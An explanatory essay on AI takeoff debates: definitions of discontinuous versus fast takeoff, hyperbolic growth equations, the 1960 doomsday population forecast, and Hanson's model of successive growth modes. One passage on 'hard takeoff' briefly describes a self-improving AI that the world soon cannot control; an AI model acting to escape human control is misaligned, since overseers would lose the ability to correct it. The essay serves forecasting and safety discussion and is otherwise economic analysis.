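# Discontinuous and Fast AI Takeoff: A Step Change in Growth or One Accelerating Trend

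## What "discontinuous" and "fast" mean in the takeoff debate

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from economically useful to far beyond human ability, along with the growth that accompanies it. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued since the late 2000s about how a takeoff would unfold, and much of the argument is about whether it would be discontinuous and whether it would be fast. A takeoff is discontinuous if AI capability jumps at some point to a new level or a new rate of growth. It is fast if it is very rapid by historical standards. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI that can stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. A takeoff can have either property without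 the other, but writers have often used "fast" and "slow" to describe both.

### The vocabulary of growth

Most of the measures used in the debate come from economics. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. If GWP is $100 trillion in one year and $103 trillion in the next, its growth rate is 3 percent a year. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. At 3 percent a year, it is a little over 23 years.

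Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes equally long. At 3 percent a year, gross world product (GWP) grows from $100 trillion to $200 trillion in about 23 years, and to $400 trillion in another 23.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the quantity. In the simplest case, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If the first doubling takes 24 years, the next takes 12, then 6, then 3. The total stays below 48 years no matter how many doublings are added, so the formula reaches infinity at year 48. No real economy can do that, so real growth must depart from the formula before then. But the same rule produces both the 24-year doubling time at the start and the six-month doubling time at year 47, with no special event in between.

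A growth mode is a period with one characteristic growth rate, such as farming or industry in the economist Robin Hanson's model. Hanson estimates that a farming economy doubles every 909 years and a fully industrial one every 6.3 years, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom reports in *Superintelligence* (2014).

### A step, or one steep curve

Sammy Martin, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, distinguishes the two properties in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) and uses the same definitions in *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020), published a few months later. Martin calls AI progress discontinuous only if it involves "a switch to a new growth mode". On a chart, either AI capability or its rate of change would then appear as a step function, which stays at one value and then jumps to another. A takeoff can be fast within "one single growth mode" if that mode is hyperbolic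 or follows some other very fast-growing function.

A step in level and a step in rate look different on a chart. Suppose the best AI system scores 100 on some scale of ability and the record rises by 10 points a year. If a new system scores 500 and the record then goes back to rising by 10 points a year, that is a step in level, and the line has a gap. If no system leaps ahead but from some month onward the record rises by 10 points a week, that is a step in rate, and the line has a corner. Bostrom's picture of takeoff, as Martin reads it, has two such corners, and capability need not jump at either. The first comes when AI can do every cognitive task a human can and starts to improve itself, and the second comes when AI does most of the work of its own improvement.

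Martin's main illustration is GWP over the last 10,000 years, which Martin thinks fits a hyperbolic pattern. One could call this history continuous because it follows a single trend, or discontinuous because on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution "exploded out of nowhere". Bostrom takes the second view, treating the adoption of farming and the industrial revolution as two step changes in the rate of growth. The size of the speedup makes this view tempting. Bostrom measures growth by how long the world takes to add enough output to keep another million people alive at subsistence level, which was about two centuries around 5000 BC and is ninety minutes today. On Bostrom's chart of the last 10,000 years, world output runs flat along the bottom and then turns upward at what looks like a right angle.

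However, a right angle on such a chart is weak evidence of a step, because the smooth hyperbola described above also produces one. If the hyperbola starts at $100 trillion, it reaches $1,600 trillion after 45 years and $48,000 trillion about five weeks before it goes to infinity. On a chart tall enough to show the last figure, the first 45 years look nearly flat.

Martin calls such trends "continuous, but fast", and takes the usage from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had argued that AI would be "just another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing". Christiano uses "step" to mean a further stage of the same curve, in which the growth rate rises again without a discontinuity in output or even in the rate.

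Given these definitions, Martin argues that the camps are closer than they sound. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that progress would be very fast once there was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They disagree about what comes before AGI. Martin places Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, among those who expect a sudden break, and Christiano and Hanson among those who expect continuous progress. Hanson fits poorly in the second group, because a history of successive growth modes, with AI bringing the next one, is discontinuous by Martin's own definition. Hanson does deny that a single project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but that claim is about who gets the growth and doesn't settle whether growth is continuous.

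A takeoff can be fast or slow, and continuous or discontinuous, which makes four combinations. The hypothetical trajectories below each start from a world economy growing by about 3 percent a year.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **No step** | GWP doubles in 24 years, then in 12, 6, 3 and 1.5, as AI does a slightly larger share of research every year. | Growth creeps up from 3 to 5 percent over a century, while AI overtakes people in one occupation after another. |
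| **Step** | Growth stays at 3 percent until an AI system starts to redesign itself. From that month on, GWP doubles every two weeks. | One discovery lifts growth from 3 to 6 percent within a year. Growth stays there, GWP needs 12 years to double, and AI far beyond human ability is still decades off. |

A slow but discontinuous takeoff gets little attention, though nothing rules it out. In Martin's simulation, weak self-improvement leads to a much slower takeoff, even when the self-improvement begins fairly abruptly.

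A fast but continuous takeoff causes the most confusion, because people tend to take "continuous" to mean "manageable". *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart differ very little in height but one would still not want to ski down. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from 20 percent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

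AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a feedback loop in which each advance in AI makes the next one a little quicker. Such gradual acceleration is not strictly a discontinuity, but if the growth rate rose far enough in a short enough time, people living through it would find it much like one.

### Why mathematical continuity is not what is meant

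In mathematics, a function is continuous if it has no gaps, so that a small enough change in time always gives as small a change in value as one likes. Nearly every imaginable takeoff is continuous in this sense. Suppose the score in the earlier example climbs from 100 to 10,000 in an hour along a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve has no gaps, but on a chart with one point a month it still looks like a sudden jump. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that one can model an AI system's capability as a continuous function even in the most abrupt scenario. Conversely, even the steadiest progress is discontinuous by this definition if it is measured by the best available score, because developers release systems one at a time and the score rises in steps.

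People in the debate use "discontinuous" more loosely, to mean a large departure from the earlier trend within a period too short for anyone to respond. This definition leaves several choices open, and some of the disagreements arise because people make those choices differently.

Defining a discontinuity requires choosing what to compare. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, usually uses the term to mean that one system does much better than the system before it, according to a remark recorded in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018). A sudden improvement during the training of a single system matters to her only if the finished system is far ahead of its predecessor.

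Whether takeoff looks continuous also depends on which quantity one plots. In the exchange that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published, Yudkowsky observes that one can always find some part of a process that is continuous. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, added only a little innovation to earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go-playing ability. Yudkowsky's observation is correct, and smooth inputs do not guarantee smooth results, but a jump in one skill also need not show up in any broader measure of ability.

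The distinction between AI capability and world output matters most here, since Martin's definition concerns capability but the accompanying illustration concerns GWP. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish "capabilities takeoff speed" from "impact takeoff speed". The two can diverge widely. If AI-driven production starts at 0.1 percent of the economy and doubles every year while everything else stands still, it adds 0.1 percent to total output in the first year and about a third in the tenth. AI-driven production grows at a constant rate throughout, but GWP barely grows for years and then grows rapidly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes this kind of case, where takeoff is slow technologically but fast economically.

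Matthew Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, defines a continuous takeoff as one roughly in line with what people would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. Barnett also notes a difficulty with this definition. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the previous century's trend would have been badly wrong. A forecaster who had fitted a hyperbola to the previous several thousand years would at least have expected an acceleration. Whether the change counts as continuous therefore depends on which trend the forecaster extends, and no definition of "continuous" can settle which is the right one.

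### How the words became tangled

The oldest label, "hard takeoff" or "Foom", comes from Yudkowsky, who debated the idea with Hanson in the late 2000s. It combined the claims that a single AI would improve itself, that it would do so very quickly, and that the rest of the world would soon be unable to control it. Hanson's opposing view became known as "slow" takeoff, although Barnett points out that Hanson thought AI could make the world economy double on a timescale of months.

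In 2014 Bostrom set most of that terminology aside and classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from roughly human-level machine intelligence to strong superintelligence, a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. In Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but didn't rule out a slow one. The classes differ in how much people could do in response. Over decades, governments could adapt and engineers could test each more powerful system in turn, but over a few hours people could do little that they hadn't prepared beforehand. The classes don't depend on whether the takeoff includes a step, so a two-year takeoff is moderate either way.

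Takeoffs are also hard to time. According to AI Impacts, the criteria for deciding that a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. AI is also likely to pass people in some abilities long before others, so there would be no single moment of "human level" from which to start measuring. Barnett credits this objection to the researcher Tobias Baumann.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) then gave "slow" a different meaning. In his account, a fast takeoff looks like a breakthrough within a small group, and a slow one looks like a continuous acceleration spread over the wider economy or a large firm. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Such a takeoff is slow only compared with Foom. Christiano expected years to pass between AI that could raise economic growth to about 50 percent a year and AI that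 could raise it to 100 percent.

These definitions could label the same scenario in three different ways. Suppose AI takes three years to go from human level to strong superintelligence along a single smooth curve, and world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. This takeoff is moderate in Bostrom's classes, slow by Christiano's test, and fast by Martin's definitions.

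Barnett compiled the 2020 list because people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff so often turned out, when pressed, to mean something unexpected. The entries differ mainly in what they measure:

- Foom and Hanson's reply to it turn on whether one project outstrips the world. So does the contrast, which Barnett takes from the researcher Kaj Sotala, between "individual" and "collective" takeoff.
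- Bostrom's classes measure clock time.
- Barnett's own "continuous takeoff" measures departure from past trends. Its near opposite is the "event horizon", a point after which existing models of the future stop working.
- Christiano's definition measures how abruptly economic growth speeds up. Since Christiano defines fast takeoff as the absence of a slow one, Barnett adds "no takeoff" for the view that growth never becomes very high, perhaps never above 30 percent in a year.
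- Baumann's "soft takeoff" depends on how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a larger share of economic activity. Baumann allows for measuring time by the pace of economic or social change as well as by the calendar.
- Eric Drexler, who expects many specialised AI services in place of one general system, treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. On that view the world's technology already improves itself, and a lone machine rewriting its own code is only the far end of the scale.

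Barnett also reports that some readers disliked "continuous" and preferred "gradual" or "incremental", because a mathematically continuous function can be far from gradual.

The longest-running complaint is about the word "slow". Christiano had written that slow takeoff seems to mean "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". Martin explains that if somewhat capable AI already speeds up research, progress accelerates before AI reaches human level, so the whole process takes less time for a given difficulty of the research. In 2024 the LessWrong writer Raemon objected to the term on these grounds in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more years, and feared that policymakers would make the same mistake and plan for time they did not have. One commenter remembered people who had dismissed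 Foom as science fiction and recommended Christiano's slow takeoff as the sensible alternative, with little sense of how drastic a change Christiano was describing.

In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky rejects the claim that a slow takeoff means a sooner impact. He objects that the impact comes sooner only relative to the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable, and the two sides don't agree on that date. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect that date to be later, so measured from the present, their forecast puts the large impact later too. Martin and Raemon are right that early help from AI brings superintelligence sooner if the research is equally hard. But Yudkowsky is describing what people actually believe, and beliefs about jumps tend to go with beliefs about difficulty. Whether a takeoff is called "slow" is therefore a poor guide to whether it will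 arrive sooner or later.

Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and would have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous" but expected that nobody would keep using such long words. The replies showed that a better adjective would not be enough. One commenter cared most about the time between the first AI able to transform the world and AI that is generally superhuman, and showed that this time can be short even when progress is smooth and superhuman AI is far away. For example, if building larger systems is enough, and transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train while superhuman AI takes 10³⁴, both might be many years off and yet could arrive within a year of each other. Another commenter objected to any pair of opposites, since one person uses "slow" to mean more than ten years and another uses it to mean more than six months. This commenter preferred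 to name a start and an end and give the time between them in numbers.

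## How a single law of growth can become explosive

A fast but continuous takeoff needs growth that speeds up while following the same rule. One short equation describes such growth. Researchers applied it to world population in 1960, later to world output, and more recently to AI research.

### The equation and its doubling rule

Let y be a growing quantity, such as GWP, and let t be time in years. The equation is

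dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

In the equation dy/dt = a·y^(1+b), the left side is the amount y gains per year. Dividing both sides by y gives the proportional growth rate, a·y^b. The constant a sets the overall pace, and b sets how strongly the growth rate responds to size. Doubling y doubles the growth rate if b = 1 and multiplies it by about 1.4 if b = 0.5.

To solve the equation when b is not zero, move everything containing y to one side, which gives y^(−1−b) dy = a dt. Then integrate from a starting value y₀ at time zero:

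y₀^(−b) − y^(−b) = a·b·t

Rearranging gives

y = (y₀^(−b) − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

If b is positive, the expression in brackets shrinks at a constant rate and reaches zero at time T = 1/(a·b·y₀^b). As it approaches zero, y goes to infinity. Anyone who knows a, b and the starting value y₀ can calculate T in advance.

The same solution gives y a doubling time of (1 − 2^(−b))·y^(−b)/(a·b). Doubling y multiplies y^(−b) by 2^(−b) and leaves the rest of the expression unchanged, so each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. If the first takes D years, the infinite series of doublings takes D/(1 − 2^(−b)) years.

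When b = 0, the equation becomes dy/dt = a·y, and its solution is the exponential y = y₀·e^(a·t). The growth rate no longer depends on size. Since 2^0 = 1, every doubling takes as long as the last, and y never reaches infinity. In every row of the table below, the first doubling takes 1,000 years.

| b | Second doubling | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (a constant amount per year) | 2,000 years | never |
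| 0 (exponential) | 1,000 years | never |
| 0.5 | 707 years | year 3,414 |
| 1 | 500 years | year 2,000 |
| 2 | 250 years | year 1,333 |

Any b above zero produces a final date, but that date can be very far off if b is small. With b = 0.01, the series in this example would last about 145,000 years, and for a long time the curve would be hard to distinguish from an exponential.

When b = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 1,000 years, the second 500, and the tenth just under two. The first ten take 1,998 years in total and multiply y by 1,024, and all the remaining doublings fit into the two years before year 2,000. The solution simplifies to y = y₀·2,000/(2,000 − t), and the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left until year 2,000. It is 0.05 percent a year at the start, 1 percent in year 1,900 and 10 percent in year 1,990.

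### The same curve on three charts

On a linear chart, this curve looks like an explosion, with the same near right angle as Bostrom's chart of world output. If the chart ends in year 1,998, the curve stays within the bottom 0.4 percent of the chart's height for the first 1,500 years.

A logarithmic chart gives every tenfold increase the same height, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Hyperbolic growth bends upward along its whole length, from almost flat to almost vertical. A sudden switch from slow to fast exponential growth would appear as two straight lines meeting at a corner.

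A log-log chart also rescales time. Its horizontal axis shows the years left until T, with the stretch from 1,000 years to 100 as wide as the stretch from 100 to 10. The hyperbola is a straight line on this chart because y^(−b) is proportional to the time left.

The same law produces the whole curve, including the explosion on the linear chart, since a and b have the same values in year 1,999 as in year 1. The year when the curve seems to turn upward depends on where the chart ends. If the chart ends in year 1,900, the curve passes half its final height in year 1,800. If it ends in year 1,998, the curve passes half its final height in year 1,996, and the rise that looked dramatic on the first chart looks flat. A real change in the law would appear at the same date on both charts.

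David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, plots GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019 on all three kinds of chart. The linear chart looks like a hockey stick. On the logarithmic chart, even the best straight line fits badly. On the log-log chart, whose time axis counts down to 2047, a straight line follows the points closely, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle ripples". However, Roodman also found, using statistical tests, that nineteenth-century growth was surprisingly fast for a single trend.

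### Why a larger economy might grow faster

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the b = 1 equation from two assumptions about how people lived for most of history. The first, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that land is limited, so extra people lower output per person, and population rises only until income falls to the level at which births and deaths balance. Better technology therefore leads to more people at the same standard of living. If land accounts for a third of production, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.

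Kremer also assumes that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves it fully available to everyone else. Any number of farmers can copy the design of a plough, for example, even though each plough can work only one field at a time. In his model, each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. A population ten times as large therefore produces ten times as many inventions, and because everyone can use all of them, technology improves at ten times the percentage rate.

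Under these assumptions, population grows in proportion to technology, and technology's growth rate is proportional to population. So the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. If technology instead improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially.

Kremer's figures roughly follow this pattern. In 10,000 BC there were about 4 million people, and the population was growing by 0.0045 percent a year. In 1960 there were about 3 billion, and the population was growing by 2 percent a year. Population had increased about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. Growth was uneven in between, with none in the century of the Mongol invasions and a decline during the Black Death, and the earliest figures rest on archaeological guesswork. Kremer also compares societies that had no technological contact with one another. Those with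 more land, and hence more people at the start, had faster technological change. This comparison is useful because a worldwide trend alone can't show whether population drives technology or the two merely rise together.

The result does not depend on b being exactly 1. Kremer considers the case where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so proportional progress gets harder as technology advances. The population growth rate is then proportional to roughly the two-thirds power of population. Each doubling takes about 0.63 times as long as the last, and the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date.

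In Roodman's numerical example, an economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Over the first generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so over the next generation each input gains four units instead of one and rises from 2 to 6. Tripling all four inputs multiplies output by 3 × 3 = 9, from 4 to 36. After one more generation, each input would reach 42 and output 1,764.

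Growth is explosive here because technology grows along with the other inputs. If technology stayed at one unit while the other inputs kept growing by reinvestment, output would grow exponentially, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8.

The economist Robert Solow's growth model, which became standard from the 1950s, rules out the acceleration by assumption. In it, people invest part of output in capital such as machines, but technology and the number of workers grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Technology might improve by 1 percent a year, for example, however rich the society is. Adding machines cannot keep growth accelerating, because each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before. Growth therefore settles at a steady rate that depends only on those two fixed rates. Solow knew of the alternative and joked about models in which a quantity "will exceed any stated bound before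 Christmas".

Solow's assumption suited the evidence from industrial countries, where output per person had grown fairly steadily for about a century. But richer societies spend more on research, which the assumption leaves out. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers a possible explanation of why growth accelerated in the past but has been steady in modern times. Until about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. Then people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the link from output to people. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, without accelerating.

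On this account, the equation stopped working because one link in its mechanism failed, and it could hold again if something replaced that link. If AI systems could do people's work, including research, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson considers explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, partly because a few tasks that resist automation could hold back everything else.

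### The doomsday equation

The most famous use of the equation came more than three decades before Kremer's model. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) forecast that world population would go to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then grow faster. To test this, they fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had b very close to 1, and the curve reached infinity in the year 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years.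 The curve's typical error was about 7 percent.

The predicted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The margin of error runs from May 2021 to May 2032.

With b close to 1, each doubling should take about half the time remaining. The paper prints this fraction as 0.445, but its own equations give 0.50. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula's doubling time had fallen to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

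For decades the formula did well. In the comparison below, its values are for the middle of each year. The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's table, and the last one comes from *News just in* by the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |

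*Science* returned to the forecast under headlines such as "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987), which Stuart Umpleby has collected. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

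The growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. The formula required annual population growth to rise from about 1.5 percent in 1960 to 2.7 percent in 1990. Actual growth was about 2 percent in the 1960s and then fell, dropping below the required rate in the mid-1970s. Because population had grown faster than the formula required in the 1960s, the total did not fall below the curve until the 1990s. Anyone who compared only totals would have missed the failure for some fifteen years. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) likewise dates the start of the divergence to the 1960s.

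Doubling times show the same change. In Hart's figures, population took 121 years to grow from 1 to 2 billion, which it reached in 1926, and another 48 years to reach 4 billion. Under hyperbolic growth with b = 1, the next doubling would have taken 24 years. It actually took 48, so growth over those 96 years was close to exponential.

The world had about 8.3 billion people when the predicted date arrived in November 2026. Demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Hart notes that women have 2.2 children on average, down from five in 1960. Humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps the population constant in the long run, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility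 Rate?* (2026). The population can still grow for a while because many people are young enough to have children. Hart puts the peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century, while Victor Yakovenko puts it near 2030 in his re-analysis, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

Cohen's explanation for the failure is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which said that stopping population growth would require cutting the birth rate to about half and having just over two children per family. The birth rate has since fallen by half, from 32 to 16 births a year per thousand people. Von Foerster and colleagues did not foresee how this would happen. They imagined a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold population at a chosen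 level, and thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. They mentioned heavy taxes on large families as one proposal. In Kremer's fuller model, the reason is more ordinary. When technology improves faster than population can respond, incomes rise, and at high incomes people tend to have fewer children.

Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls from a conversation with von Foerster that he meant the doomsday date as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a system that can adapt. The demonstration worked, although the same rule had described two thousand years of population history to within about 7 percent.

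### What an infinity in a model means

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette treat the date when such a model reaches infinity as a sign of an abrupt transition to a new regime. Their fits to population and economic data put that date at 2052, give or take ten years, and they take the peak in population growth around 1970 as evidence that the transition has begun.

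Population growth slowed down, but the formula can fail near its infinity without growth slowing. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth law. The approximation holds only while the feedback from population size is weak, and it breaks down near the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite, because the feedback is strong by then. The general law grows even faster than the hyperbola, so correcting this error would make the infinity come earlier.

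Roodman looks for the limit on explosive growth in what growth models omit, including natural resources and delay. When Roodman adds a stock of resources that production uses up, simulated output still shoots upward, but then exhausts the resources and collapses. The equation also assumes that every new dollar of output goes back into growth at once and that every new idea spreads instantly, whereas real inventions take years to develop and adopt.

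Delay alone can keep output from becoming infinite at a finite date, as the example with outputs of 1, 4 and 36 shows. If that economy reinvested continuously at the same rate, its output would become infinite at the end of the first generation. Because it reinvests only once per generation, its output at that point is 4. Output then rises to 36 and 1,764, growing faster than any exponential but remaining finite at every date.

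The same issue now arises for AI. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a model in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. For some values of its constants, the model reaches infinity at a finite date, which the paper treats as the point where the model stops being valid. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a true infinity is harder to reach than such models suggest, because the generation time, the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, must shrink rapidly towards zero. If developing a better AI system always took at least a month, for instance, AI capability could not become infinite at any finite date, but each month's improvement could still be far larger than the last.

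## How a new growth mode takes over an economy

Growth can also accelerate without following an accelerating law. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes history as a few exponentials, each with a fixed doubling time. The world economy speeds up when a faster exponential outgrows a slower one. Hanson revised the paper in May and October 2000, and the fitted numbers below come from the May 2000 version.

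### Adding exponentials together

Hanson fits the model to 54 estimates of world output over the last two million years. Direct estimates cover only the last century or two. For earlier periods the economic historian Brad DeLong inferred output from population, since most people lived near subsistence. The simplest version of the model is a sum:

GWP = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Each T is the doubling time of one mode, and each c is that mode's size at date zero. A new mode can start out tiny, but because it doubles faster than the older modes, it eventually makes up most of the economy, which then grows at roughly the new mode's rate.

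Hanson needed four terms for a good fit, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The first two correspond to hunting and farming, and the last to industry. The 58-year term, the largest from 1730 to 1903, is harder to interpret. Hanson thinks it is there only because a plain sum switches from farming to industry too abruptly.

He therefore replaced the plus sign with a formula that economists use to describe how well one input substitutes for another, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form:

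C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a sets how sharp the transition is. (This a is unrelated to the a in the hyperbolic equation.) When a = 1, C is x + y. When a is extremely large, C equals the larger of x and y, so growth stays at the old rate until y overtakes x and then switches at once to the new rate.

Differentiating the formula shows what happens in between. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is

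w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

Suppose the new mode is a tenth the size of the old one. Its weight is 9 percent if a = 1, 0.4 percent if a = 2.4, and 45 percent if a = 0.094. Once it is ten times the size of the old one, the three weights are 91, 99.6 and 55 percent. A small a therefore spreads the transition over a very long period. As a approaches zero, the weight stays at one half and growth stays at the average of the two rates. (Hanson's paper has the rates adding up in this case, which is a slip.)

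Three exponentials joined in this way fit slightly better than four added together, with an average error of 1.7 percent instead of 1.8 and the same number of free parameters.

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the larger term | Speedup over the previous mode | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 152-fold | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold | 0.094 |

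The speedup for hunting is measured against the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Hanson treats brain growth as the mode before there was an economy.

### Why industry arrived slowly

With these parameters, the weight on farming takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, and the weight on industry takes about 430. Industry took over in fewer years, but much more slowly relative to its doubling time. A farming economy doubles fewer than three times in 2,400 years, while a fully industrial one would double 68 times in 430.

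The table below gives the doubling time of world output that Hanson's parameters imply for different years, and what it would have been if farming and industry had simply added up. The last column gives the doubling time around each date according to DeLong's estimates, as listed in *Hyperbolic growth*.

| Year | Hanson's fit (a = 0.094) | Plain sum (a = 1) | Recorded doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
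| 1700 | 148 years | 909 years | 200 years |
| 1800 | 62 years | 909 years | 100 years |
| 1900 | 27 years | 909 years | 40 years |
| 2000 | 14 years | 59 years | over 20 years |

In Hanson's fit, growth has been speeding up for centuries, and no single date marks the start of industry. If the same farming and industry modes were simply added together, the world would still have been growing at the farming rate in 1900.

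Hanson explains the difference by how the modes interact. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming mostly replaced hunting. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology often improved farming. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* also points to a sharper farming transition. Before 3000 BC, world output seems to have doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. This seems not to have happened since, including during the industrial revolution.

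The names "farming" and "industry" can't be taken quite literally. If the industry mode overtakes the farming mode only in 2020, much of the modern non-farm economy must belong to the farming mode. To understand what the industry mode is, Hanson looked for things that were already growing at its pace before the whole economy sped up. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. He takes this as weak evidence that the industry mode is based on networks of specialists who share knowledge.

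### A new sector inside an old economy

A fast mode can take over without a jump. For example, suppose a new sector makes up 1 percent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3.5 percent a year. Total output is the sum of the two, so a = 1.

| Year | New sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
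| 6 | 34% | 37% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% |
| 10 | 88% | 88% |
| 15 | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The growth rate rises every year, never by more than about 15 percentage points. The new sector doubles annually and the old economy grows by 3.5 percent throughout, including in year 7, when the new sector becomes the larger of the two. Three years before the table begins, the new sector was 0.14 percent of output and raised total growth from 3.5 to about 3.6 percent, an increase nobody would have noticed among the usual fluctuations.

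The growth rate levels off afterwards, whereas under a hyperbolic law it would keep rising along with output. Between year 0 and year 7, output grows 2.5-fold and the growth rate rises almost 12-fold. Over the next ten years, output grows about 500-fold, but the growth rate doesn't quite double because it can't exceed 100 percent. In year 6, with the growth rate still climbing steeply, an economist would find it hard to tell which of these two patterns the economy was following.

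The example assumes that the new sector keeps its pace as it grows. Hanson points out that this almost never happens. Many industries grow much faster than the economy for a while, then slow down because the size of the economy limits them. A new mode is the rare case in which the economy reorganises around the fast sector and speeds up to match it.

### Why a faster mode might have to wait

An economy can double every 15 years, but for a long time doubling took 900. Hanson's simplest explanation is that a growth mode may be impossible in an economy below a certain size, density or level of technology. For instance, a journal for specialists in one branch of chemistry needs enough such specialists to write and read it. In a variant of this idea, a larger economy has more chances to find the new mode by chance. Either way, the transition comes when the economy reaches roughly a certain size.

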